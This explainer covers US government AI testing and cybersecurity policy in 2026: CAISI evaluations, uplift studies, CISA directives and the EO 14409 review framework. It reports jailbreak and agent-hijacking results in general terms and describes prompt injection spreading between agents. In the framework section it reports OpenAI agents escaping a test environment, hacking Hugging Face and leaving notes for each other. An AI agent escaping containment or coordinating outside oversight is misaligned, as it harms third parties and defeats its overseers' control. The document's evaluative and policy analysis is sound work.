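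When CAISI (2026) evaluated another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, it scored the model at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

The method's main weakness is that it gives each model a single ability score, so a model that is strong in mathematics and weak in hacking could score the same as one with the opposite strengths. CAISI partly addresses this by fitting a separate scale for cyber skills. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, on the overall scale, and Opus 4.6, which was four months older than GLM-5.2, on the cyber scale.

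CAISI tested whether models refuse harmful requests, with the American models' public safeguards switched back on. It sent each model 30 openly malicious requests, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to ignore its rules). GLM-5.2 refused most of them. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve building real attacks but state no bad intent. Its safeguards seem to depend heavily on how a request is worded.

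GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct. A model that confidently gave useless answers would therefore look more dangerous on this test than it is.

The results on hijacking were better for Z.ai. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that continually generates new attacks, and GLM-5.2 seemed to resist them longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as the closed American ones.

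CAISI acknowledges that its safeguard results show only how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts alone, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals by altering the weights. It notes that people who use the model through Z.ai's own service might get different results. Small choices in how the tests are run also change the scores. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai supplies, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

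**Findings for the developer.** CAISI published its findings about GLM-5.2, so Z.ai could read them when everyone else did. Early testing with an American partner is useful because CAISI can tell the company first. If CAISI found a jailbreak that worked on Tern, it could describe it to Larkfield, and Larkfield could block it before release. CAISI could then try again. Publishing the jailbreak immediately would help attackers, which is one good reason to keep some results private. But keeping them private also prevents outsiders from seeing how often a company acts on what CAISI tells it.

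### The published evaluations

All the model evaluations NIST has listed since June 2025 are of Chinese models, with American models included for comparison. The Action Plan called for this kind of report, and evaluators who download a model have no agreement with its developer to keep information confidential.

The first report, on DeepSeek, appeared on September 30, 2025. CAISI compared three of the company's models with four American ones, including GPT-5 and Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow a hijacker's instructions.

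Lutnick told the public that the report showed "American AI dominates". Some of CAISI's later findings did not fit that message, even though the agency is under him. In its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, CAISI put the model slightly ahead of GPT-5 on one mathematics test, by 93.1% to 91.8%. Kimi was far behind on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with 40.0% to GPT-5's 73.5%.

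CAISI also tested Kimi K2 Thinking for political censorship. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party talking points in the test when the questions were in Chinese, and 7% when they were in English. CAISI had added questions since the DeepSeek report and warned against comparing the two reports' scores directly.

The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro followed on May 1, 2026. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference came partly from the choice of tests. On a test of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, but on a partly private test of abstract reasoning they scored 46% and 79%. CAISI's lower estimate is more convincing than DeepSeek's because CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance,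 so it could not have picked the ones that made the Chinese model look bad.

In its first report, in September 2025, CAISI found that an American model did similar work to DeepSeek's best for 35% less on average. By May 2026, however, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

In July 2026 CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber skills, and the model's hosting set-up limited the tests that the institutes could run. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 earlier that month, so differences of a few points between reports don't mean much. Kimi K3 never reached the top milestone, which is running arbitrary code on the target. The strongest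 models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. They also noted that the simulation has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route to the end. Completing it therefore doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended network such as a bank's.

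UK AISI had also independently compared open-weight and closed models, and found that open-weight models trailed by less than in 2025, when the gap was 6 to 10 months. It cautioned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report that CAISI published its assessment on September 17 and found GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In their own tests, GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic sells a rival to GLM-5.3 and has an interest in that comparison, so it is useful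 that CAISI, a government tester, also examined the model.

### DualChem and the limits of a chemistry score

CAISI also builds tests with outside partners. The chemistry benchmark DualChem, which Scale AI published in October 2026, came from a research agreement that Scale and CAISI had announced in February 2025. Scale asked which national security topic to start with, and the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop. Experts selected the benchmark's 600 questions, and evaluators with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed them. The topics include how to design and make molecules.

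Accuracy was generally about 50%, and about 67% for the best models, but the pattern of refusals surprised Scale's researchers more. They did not find that models refused more often as a question's danger rose and its benefit fell, although a sensible model would.

DualChem can show that a model answers risky questions correctly, but not that the answers would get an amateur any closer to a weapon. The amateur might have found them in a library, or might fail at a practical step that the questions leave out. NIST describes this as a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what people take it to measure. Its example is a score on maths problems that people present as a measure of mathematical reasoning.

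The same problem affects every benchmark in CAISI's reports, and the field has few established ways of dealing with it. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guideline on which NIST took comments until March 31, 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

### Measuring uplift

Testers eventually have to study people to find out whether a model helps them do harm. On November 24, 2026, CAISI published a draft guideline on such studies, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Each study needs a baseline, which NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, calls the "status quo".

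The basic calculation subtracts one group's success rate from another's. Suppose Larkfield recruits 100 volunteers with no training in chemistry and randomly splits them into two equal groups. Asking them to plan a weapon would be unethical, so they work on a harmless task that requires similar skills. If 12 of the 50 people with a search engine succeed (24%), and 20 of the 50 who also have Tern succeed (40%), the uplift is 16 percentage points.

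Larkfield could not be confident in that figure. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 34 points, so the result is consistent with anything from no help to a great deal of help. If 500 volunteers produced the same percentages, the interval would narrow to about 8 to 24 points. That study would cost far more than running a benchmark, and Larkfield might have replaced Tern before the study ended.

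A company that wants a reassuring answer can run a small study, find no statistically significant difference and announce that its model gives no uplift, although such a study would be inconclusive. A good guideline would tell companies to decide in advance how large an effect would worry them, and then to recruit enough people to detect it.

How a company expresses uplift also matters. If a model raised the success rate from 1% to 5%, the company could report a gain of four percentage points or a fivefold increase. For a skill that could be used to kill thousands of people, the second description is probably more useful, since even a few extra successes would be a disaster.

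The result also depends on the choice of status quo. A search engine was an obvious baseline when few people had access to a capable model, but now anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.3. A new American model may add a lot to what an amateur hacker can do with a search engine, but little to what the same person can do with GLM-5.3. Both figures could be correct. A developer who wanted to justify a release would prefer the second, which would tend to shrink as better open-weight models came out, even if the total danger grew.

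## CISA: cybersecurity for federal agencies and critical infrastructure

CISA coordinates the work of fixing vulnerable software in civilian government and critical infrastructure. That work is still needed after a good evaluation shows that a model makes hackers more dangerous. Congress created the agency in 2018 from an older part of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA has a role in the NSA-led benchmarking of models, but the rest of its work concerns the networks that people now use AI to attack and defend.

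### Orders for agencies, offers for companies

CISA's strongest tool is the Binding Operational Directive. *BOD 26-04* (2026) defines this as "a compulsory direction" to federal executive departments and agencies to protect their information and systems, a definition taken from 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(1). Section 3553(b)(2) authorizes the secretary of homeland security, who acts through CISA, to issue directives, and section 3554 requires agencies to comply. National security systems are outside CISA's authority, and the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies largely handle security for their own systems.

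CISA can't send an order like this to a private company. A water company can ask CISA to scan its internet-facing computers for known flaws at no charge, or to help after an attack. The company can also ignore CISA entirely. Congress set out most of these services in 6 U.S.C. 659 as voluntary help.

CISA has limited compulsory power over companies. Since 2021 it has been able to subpoena an internet provider for the identity of a customer who runs a vulnerable system in critical infrastructure. CISA can then warn the customer but can't make them fix anything. It also regulated security at high-risk chemical plants until Congress let that programme lapse in July 2023.

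The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a separate law with the same initials as the agency, encourages companies to share what they know about attacks. It protects them from some lawsuits when they share technical details of threats, but does not require them to report anything. According to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*, the act expired on October 1, 2025, and Congress revived it six weeks later, but only until the end of January 2026. Its latest extension runs out in December. Geller (2026) reported in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that three dozen business groups have asked Congress for another ten years. Without a longer extension, companies deciding whether to share threat reports can't be sure the protection will still exist next year.

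### How binding is a binding directive?

Agencies are legally required to follow CISA's directives, but many don't. In December 2024, CISA told civilian agencies to adopt a set of secure settings for their cloud software by June 2025. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that 88 of 102 agencies (86%) missed the deadline (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). By February 2026, 78 agencies still had not adopted all the settings. Some of the missing settings were basic, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login.

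The inspector general concluded that CISA lacks the authority to require full and timely compliance. CISA can set a deadline, check on progress and embarrass an agency, but it can't fine the agency or cut its budget. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has more leverage because the same statute lets it use its control over technology spending to hold agencies accountable.

Most of these agencies failed to comply even though another part of their own government had legally ordered them to, which weakens the common assumption that making a voluntary practice compulsory is enough to get it adopted. The case suggests that a duty without enforcement may achieve little more than advice. It doesn't show that binding rules fail in general, because some regulators can fine companies and CISA has no such power.

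Some experts still want more directives. In October 2026 a coalition urged CISA to issue one on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Hackers had targeted such equipment in attacks on the water sector that summer, according to *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026). Government auditors had already found that agencies were behind on required security steps for operational technology, so a new directive could have the same result as the one on cloud settings.

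### A reporting duty that has yet to begin

The main new duty for private companies will come from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Congress told CISA to write a rule under which covered organisations must report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. If an organisation does not report, CISA will be able to request the information, then subpoena it, and finally ask the Justice Department to go to court.

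The incident reporting rule is not yet in effect. CISA proposed it in April 2024, missed a statutory deadline in October 2025 and sent a final version to the White House on October 1, 2026. The review was still pending on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

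The proposed rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations in 16 sectors, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. Many commenters asked CISA to narrow it and align it with other agencies' reporting rules. The law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the final text was not public, so it is unclear how much CISA changed the rule in response.

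CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, Chris Butera, said reports are valuable because "one organization's detection is another's protection". If five hospitals each report a strange login, CISA may recognise a single campaign and warn a sixth. But CIRCIA covers incidents, so a company that discovers a dangerous flaw in its software, or a developer whose model turns out to be very good at hacking, would have nothing to report under it until somebody suffered an attack.

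### Three jobs called "AI security"

The three jobs match the focus areas of NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile: protecting AI systems, using AI for cyber defense, and resisting attackers who use AI. CISA has produced something for each, but has published the most advice on protecting AI systems.

That advice began in November 2023 with *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which CISA wrote with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the guidelines, which cover a system's design, development, deployment and operation. They recommend that developers identify possible attacks early, protect the model's weights from theft, and release the model only after testing its security. CISA asks software makers to take similar responsibility through its Secure by Design pledge.

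In May 2025 CISA, the NSA, the FBI and three foreign partners published *AI Data Security*. An attacker who can't break into a model may be able to corrupt its training data. If a bank trains a fraud detector on past payments, a criminal could slip in thousands of fraudulent ones labeled "normal". The agencies recommend recording where data came from and using digital signatures to detect changes. They also warn about data drift, in which the world changes and the training data no longer matches it. Drift can make a security tool miss threats even when nobody has tampered with the data.

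AI errors are more serious in industrial equipment because they can injure people. CISA and its Australian counterpart led work on *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025. Under these principles, a water plant that uses AI to recommend how much chlorine to add would keep a person responsible for the decision and have a way to run safely when the AI fails. The agencies also advise against letting large language models make safety decisions in such plants.

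In spring 2026, CISA published its latest guide, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). AI agents can take actions, such as editing files or filling in forms, as well as answer questions. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the guide concentrates on systems in which several agents work together, each with its own model, tools, permissions and memory. The damage from an attack is harder to limit in these systems. For example, an attacker who plants an instruction in a document that one agent reads may be able to influence a second agent that has permission to send money.

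No private company has to follow any of these guides and, like the AI RMF, they have no pass mark.

CISA's main product for using AI in defence is Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse it helps the Treasury run. To defend against attackers who use AI, CISA issued BOD 26-04 on June 10, 2026. It describes the directive as part of its response to AI services that "can assist threat actors to find and exploit vulnerabilities" (quoted in Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems*, 2026).

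The directive changes the order in which agencies install security updates, or patches. An agency may have thousands waiting, and no staff can install them all at once. CISA now tells agencies to ask four questions about a flaw:

- Does it affect a system that anyone on the internet can reach?
- Is there evidence that attackers are already using it?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would a successful attacker control the system?

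If the answer to all four questions is yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw, CyberScoop reported. A flaw in an office printer that only staff can reach can wait longer. The question about automation matters more as AI improves, because an attack that once needed a skilled person may soon need only a model and some computing time. In its notice, CISA also warned that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks.

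It is unclear whether agencies will comply. CISA's earlier directive on patching required them to report their progress but had no penalty for missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

The new directive reaches some private companies indirectly. CISA told agencies to review their contracts with the firms that run systems for them. Six days after the directive, FedRAMP (2026), the programme that clears cloud services for federal use, announced that its matching rules on vulnerabilities would become mandatory by December 7, 2026. A cloud company can still refuse to follow them, but it risks losing its federal customers.

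### What EO 14409 asked CISA to do

Section 2 of EO 14409 covers defence, and section 3 covers model testing. Trump gave CISA 30 days from June 2, 2026 to issue directives and other guidance to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, expand programmes for AI-enabled defensive tools, and help others get access to cybersecurity tools and services. According to the Federal Register text, these recipients include state and local authorities and infrastructure operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". Where appropriate, their access could include covered frontier models, which are those whose hacking capabilities pass a classified threshold.

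CISA met the first aim quickly, at least formally. It issued BOD 26-04, which directly concerns federal systems, eight days after the order.

Progress on access for small operators is harder to see. When it launched Gold Eagle in July, the White House (2026) promised to send defenders prioritised information on threats and repairs, but didn't mention giving them a model. A rural hospital may lack staff more than information. If two people run its computers, they can't fix all of the 300 flaws that a model finds in an afternoon. They would probably gain more from someone who installs the patches, or from suppliers who install them automatically.

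The order provides little money for that. It tells OMB to find out whether existing grant programmes have funds for applicants developing AI that detects vulnerabilities. It does not establish a new grant programme, although the Center for Cybersecurity Policy described it that way in a June analysis. Any funds OMB finds would go to developers of detection tools, not to a hospital that needs to act on the results. The order also expands a federal hiring scheme for cybersecurity specialists, and in September CISA was about to fill hundreds of vacancies, according to Geller (2026) in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*.

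### Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse

Trump also gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The administration announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on July 14, twelve days after the deadline.

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. If six companies use their models to scan the same popular program, its maintainers may receive six reports of one flaw, along with several reports of flaws that don't exist. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep people from scanning the same software twice, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which ones to fix first. It then helps distribute the patches.

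The Treasury houses the project, with support from CISA and the Pentagon, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The project runs inside VINCE, an existing CISA platform where people who find flaws can coordinate with those who fix them (GovCIO Media, *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*). In August, CISA and the Treasury added software to screen and organise incoming reports (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*).

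The clearinghouse takes in reports and sorts them, but how much it has achieved is unknown. The White House said at the launch that work had begun, but didn't say how many flaws had been received or fixed. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown, though they thought the project could help organisations decide what to patch first. That seems right. Sorting helps maintainers who have more reports than they can handle, but Gold Eagle can't order anyone to write or install a patch.

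It also depends on people's willingness to hand over sensitive information. A cybersecurity lawyer warned banks that reporting their flaws could expose them to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, 2026). A list of serious, unfixed flaws is also one of the most valuable things a foreign spy could steal. At launch, the administration had not explained how it would protect the data or which agency would manage daily operations (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

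The NSA's role may also deter some contributors. The agency defends American systems, but it also breaks into foreign ones, and unpatched flaws are useful for that. The government has an internal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Trump did not address in EO 14409 whether the NSA may use a flaw reported to the clearinghouse while the patch is still being prepared. If the government clearly promised that the NSA won't, it would give up the use of some flaws but would probably receive more reports.

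### One flaw, from discovery to patch

Quillpack is an invented open-source program that opens compressed files. Four volunteers maintain it, and hundreds of products include a copy. One is a web portal where patients upload their medical records. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and Aldergate, the private hospital, both use the portal.

On day 1, a security researcher asks an AI model to look for flaws in Quillpack. The model finds that an attacker could use a specially built file to take over any server that opens it. She tries this on her own computer and it works, but no federal law requires her to tell anyone.

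She reports the flaw privately to the volunteers on day 2 and agrees to keep quiet while they fix it, a practice called coordinated disclosure. In July 2026, CISA, the NSA and agencies from Japan and the Netherlands published advice on how an organisation can set up a programme for this (NSA, 2026). She also sends the flaw to Gold Eagle, whose staff confirm it, notice that another company's model also found it, and rank it near the top because so many products contain Quillpack.

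The volunteers release a patch on day 12. Nobody in government could have ordered them to write it. If all four had been on holiday, Gold Eagle could have looked for another programmer to help, but the flaw would have stayed unpatched in the meantime.

Attackers can also use the patch to find the flaw, because anyone can compare the old code with the new, and a capable model can do so in minutes. The portal's vendor needs until day 14 to put the fixed version into its own product, and on day 15 CISA sees evidence of real attacks. The portal is on the public internet, and the attack runs automatically and gives the attacker control, so the flaw now meets all four of CISA's criteria and the VA has three days to fix it.

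By this point, many organisations need to act, and CISA can give orders to only some of them:

| Who has to act | Can CISA order it? | Who else has leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Quillpack's volunteers | No | Nobody in government |
| The portal's vendor | No | Its customers, through their contracts; FedRAMP, if it sells a cleared cloud service |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Yes, by directive | OMB and the president |
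| The Army | No | The defense secretary |
| Aldergate | No | Health regulators, in general terms; its insurer |

CISA publishes an alert, which Aldergate's small computer team receives along with everyone else. CISA had "strongly encouraged" infrastructure operators to adopt the steps in BOD 26-04, as the professional association AFCEA reported, but Aldergate never adopted them. It installs updates once a month, and the next installation is on day 33.

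An attacker gets in on day 25 and locks Aldergate's records. If the CIRCIA rule were in force and covered Aldergate, the hospital would have 72 hours to tell CISA. For now it doesn't have to tell CISA, although health privacy law would still require it to notify patients and the health department if the attacker exposed patients' records. Other hospitals with the same portal might then hear of the attack weeks later, or only when they are attacked themselves.

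## The 2026 framework for testing models before release

Section 3 of EO 14409 covers AI models that are good at finding the software flaws addressed in Section 2. It gives the government a chance to examine the strongest of these models before other organisations can use them. President Trump gave officials 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to set this up.

### Section 3, clause by clause

The Treasury secretary, the defense secretary (acting through the NSA's director) and the homeland security secretary (acting through CISA's director) must design the process. They must consult the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director, so NIST's role is advisory. The order doesn't name CAISI, but CAISI could contribute through NIST or under a phrase that lets the three officials coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate".

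In the Federal Register text, the three officials share both main tasks, a classified test and a voluntary framework. The Congressional Research Service instead lists the NSA as the lead agency for the test and the Treasury as the lead for the framework. The Treasury is a reasonable choice because it is the federal agency responsible for cybersecurity in the financial sector, and banks could lose a lot from a model that is good at hacking. The research service also told Congress that the order leaves it unclear who should do technical work such as developing the benchmarks, and with what resources.

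Under clause (a), the officials must create a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and decide the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, CISA's director and others from the Defense Department. Neither the Treasury nor NIST is on that list. The wording could mean that the director sets the threshold, judges each model against it, or does both.

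The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the order doesn't mention publishing them. Because the threshold is secret, a developer has to ask the government whether its model has crossed it.

Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework, designed with developers. A developer could use it to find out whether a model still under development is covered, and to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The framework could also help the government choose trusted partners, which get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order requires confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual property protections for the government's access. Developers will want these protections because an unreleased model is a valuable target for theft, and the Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive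 model details held in federal systems could attract attackers.

The order's 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It is easy to misread as a review before public release, which is how O'Brien (2026) describes it in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Section 3 doesn't specify how long those partners should have the model before the public gets it, so a company that follows the order exactly might hold a model back from the public for a month or for much longer.

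### One model from request to release

Tern, Larkfield's chemistry model, would probably never enter this process. Section 3 covers only cyber capabilities, so it excludes a model that could help someone make nerve gas unless that model is also good at hacking. Suppose Larkfield is finishing a second model, Petrel, which is excellent at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order sets out Petrel's path to release in the steps below, except for the last, which comes after the order's provisions end.

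1. Larkfield asks the government whether Petrel is a covered frontier model. Larkfield may decline by not asking, since the order doesn't require a developer to tell anyone that it is training a powerful model.
2. Officials run the classified tests on Petrel. They need access to the model for this, so Larkfield may decline by withholding it. If Larkfield goes ahead, it may learn only that Petrel passed the threshold, not how far above it Petrel scored.
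3. The NSA's director designates Petrel as covered. Larkfield has no say at this step. The order provides no appeal, and its section 5 says that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. But the designation doesn't oblige Larkfield to do anything.
4. Larkfield gives the government access to Petrel for up to 30 days. It may decline, or offer ten days instead. Even the full period could be too short, and the Congressional Research Service lists this among the possible gaps in the scheme.
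5. Larkfield and the government choose the trusted partners, perhaps two banks, a power company and a maker of security software. The partners use Petrel to find flaws in their own systems and fix them. Larkfield may decline to give anyone early access, or object to a particular partner. The order says that the two sides "collaborate" on the choice, but not who decides if they disagree.
6. Larkfield releases Petrel to the public on a date of its own choosing. Section 3 has no approval stage, so Larkfield may decline to wait even if officials have found something alarming.

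On paper, then, Larkfield has a choice at every step except the designation.

### What section 3(c) rules out

Under clause (c), officials can't use section 3 to make developers obtain a licence, a permit or advance clearance before they build a new AI model or share it with anyone. If an NSA lawyer argued that designating Petrel gave the agency power to hold it back, Larkfield could answer that section 3 gives the agency no such power.

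But clause (c) only limits how officials may read section 3. It doesn't stop the government from restricting a model under another law, and section 5 of the order preserves agencies' existing powers.

About ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration blocked foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. O'Brien reports that Anthropic took both offline to comply, only days after unveiling them. On June 26 the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again, but only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI said that it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers approved by the administration, which had requested the limit. OpenAI added that it didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default".

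In July the government seemed to take a larger part in choosing early users. Two people told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the newest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves, through Project Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true, because choosing a model's first users is different from approving its release. Still, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes the change as a shift of power from the companies to the government.

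These events make the framework look less voluntary than its text says it is. If Larkfield declined to submit Petrel, it would have to consider whether the government might restrict the model in some other way. There is limited evidence that it would. The framework didn't exist in June, so Anthropic can't have been punished for staying out of it. Its case shows that the government can restrict a model, but not that it would do so because a developer declined a review.

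### The version finalised in August

On August 3, two days after the deadline, a White House official said that the administration had finalised the details of the tests and would discuss them with companies. The official did not immediately explain what metrics the government would use or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House also did not say when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

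Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House the next day. The companies there agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who spoke to reporters around that time.

By those accounts, the framework covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either of the last two conditions. Petrel might be the best model in the world at hacking and mediocre at everything else, and it's unclear whether that counts as state of the art. "National security risk" could be limited to hacking, as in the order, or include the biological and chemical weapons that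 CAISI also tests for. If it includes them, Tern might need a review after all.

The first condition is clearer, but it appears to exclude open-weight models, although section 3 itself makes no such exception. Testing before release is especially valuable for these models because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, whereas the developer of a closed model can still correct or withdraw it. CAISI can test open-weight models once they are public, as it did with GLM-5.2, but by then attackers can have them too. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan that they were unsure whether they could submit their models.

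A developer can hand over a model for review for up to 30 days, and officials asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible. Staff from several parts of the administration run the review. They keep the model in a high-security environment and log access to it in detail.

Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more likely to apply to the version people use. But a late review can't prevent harm that a model does inside its developer's company. Days before the August announcement, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. A review that began a month before launch could have come too late to prevent the incident.

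One reported rule might help with this, depending on whose employees it covers. Axios, as Nolan quotes it, reported that during the review "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean the developer's staff. If so, the framework restricts how a company uses an unreleased model internally, which the order never mentions. But the rule might refer to government employees, in which case it would be one of the insider-risk protections that clause (b) calls for.

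The White House had not released the framework by September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unreleased on October 13, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials have changed it since August. Conner lists several unknowns, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question affects Britain, because UK AISI tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

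### CAISI beside the framework

CAISI's part in these reviews is also not public. Its staff have more experience testing unreleased models than most of the government, so it would make sense for them to do some of the work, and the reported mix of officials could include them. But neither section 3 nor the reported details of the August framework assigns CAISI a task.

CAISI has separate access to the same models through its agreements with five large developers, which came before EO 14409 and don't depend on it. If Larkfield had such an agreement, it could send Tern to CAISI alone and Petrel to both CAISI and the NSA-led process.

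CAISI might then find Petrel no better at hacking than models already on sale, while the classified tests put it above the threshold. The NSA's director would make the decision, and the order doesn't require the director to consult NIST or CAISI. The director might have good reasons to prefer the classified result, but Larkfield would have two conflicting government assessments and no official explanation of how to reconcile them.

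### The White House accord

The August framework doesn't cover most of a developer's internal practices. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on September 29, is mainly about those practices. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but didn't sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but weren't among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May.

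The accord is one page of text and one of signatures. It says that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish four layers of controls and audits. If Larkfield followed it, the layers would work like this:

- Larkfield's engineers monitor Petrel's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), both in training and after release. They look for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that Petrel doesn't break into systems it was never meant to touch.
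- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the engineers fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that Larkfield fixes what they have found.

In some ways the accord is broader than section 3. It applies during training, so it could have revealed the behaviour of OpenAI's agents earlier than a pre-launch review would have. It also covers biological and chemical risks. But no government agency tests anything under it, and the auditor reports to the company's board, not to NIST or the NSA.

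The quality of the outside audit will depend on how much the auditor can see. One auditor might read Larkfield's policies and talk to two managers. Another might test Petrel, read internal messages and interview anyone it chose. Brundage and colleagues would place these audits at very different assurance levels. But published accounts of the accord mention no minimum level of access, so either audit might satisfy the third layer. The accounts also mention no duty to publish the auditor's findings.

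Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The phrase has no legal meaning, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment and the president's anger. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

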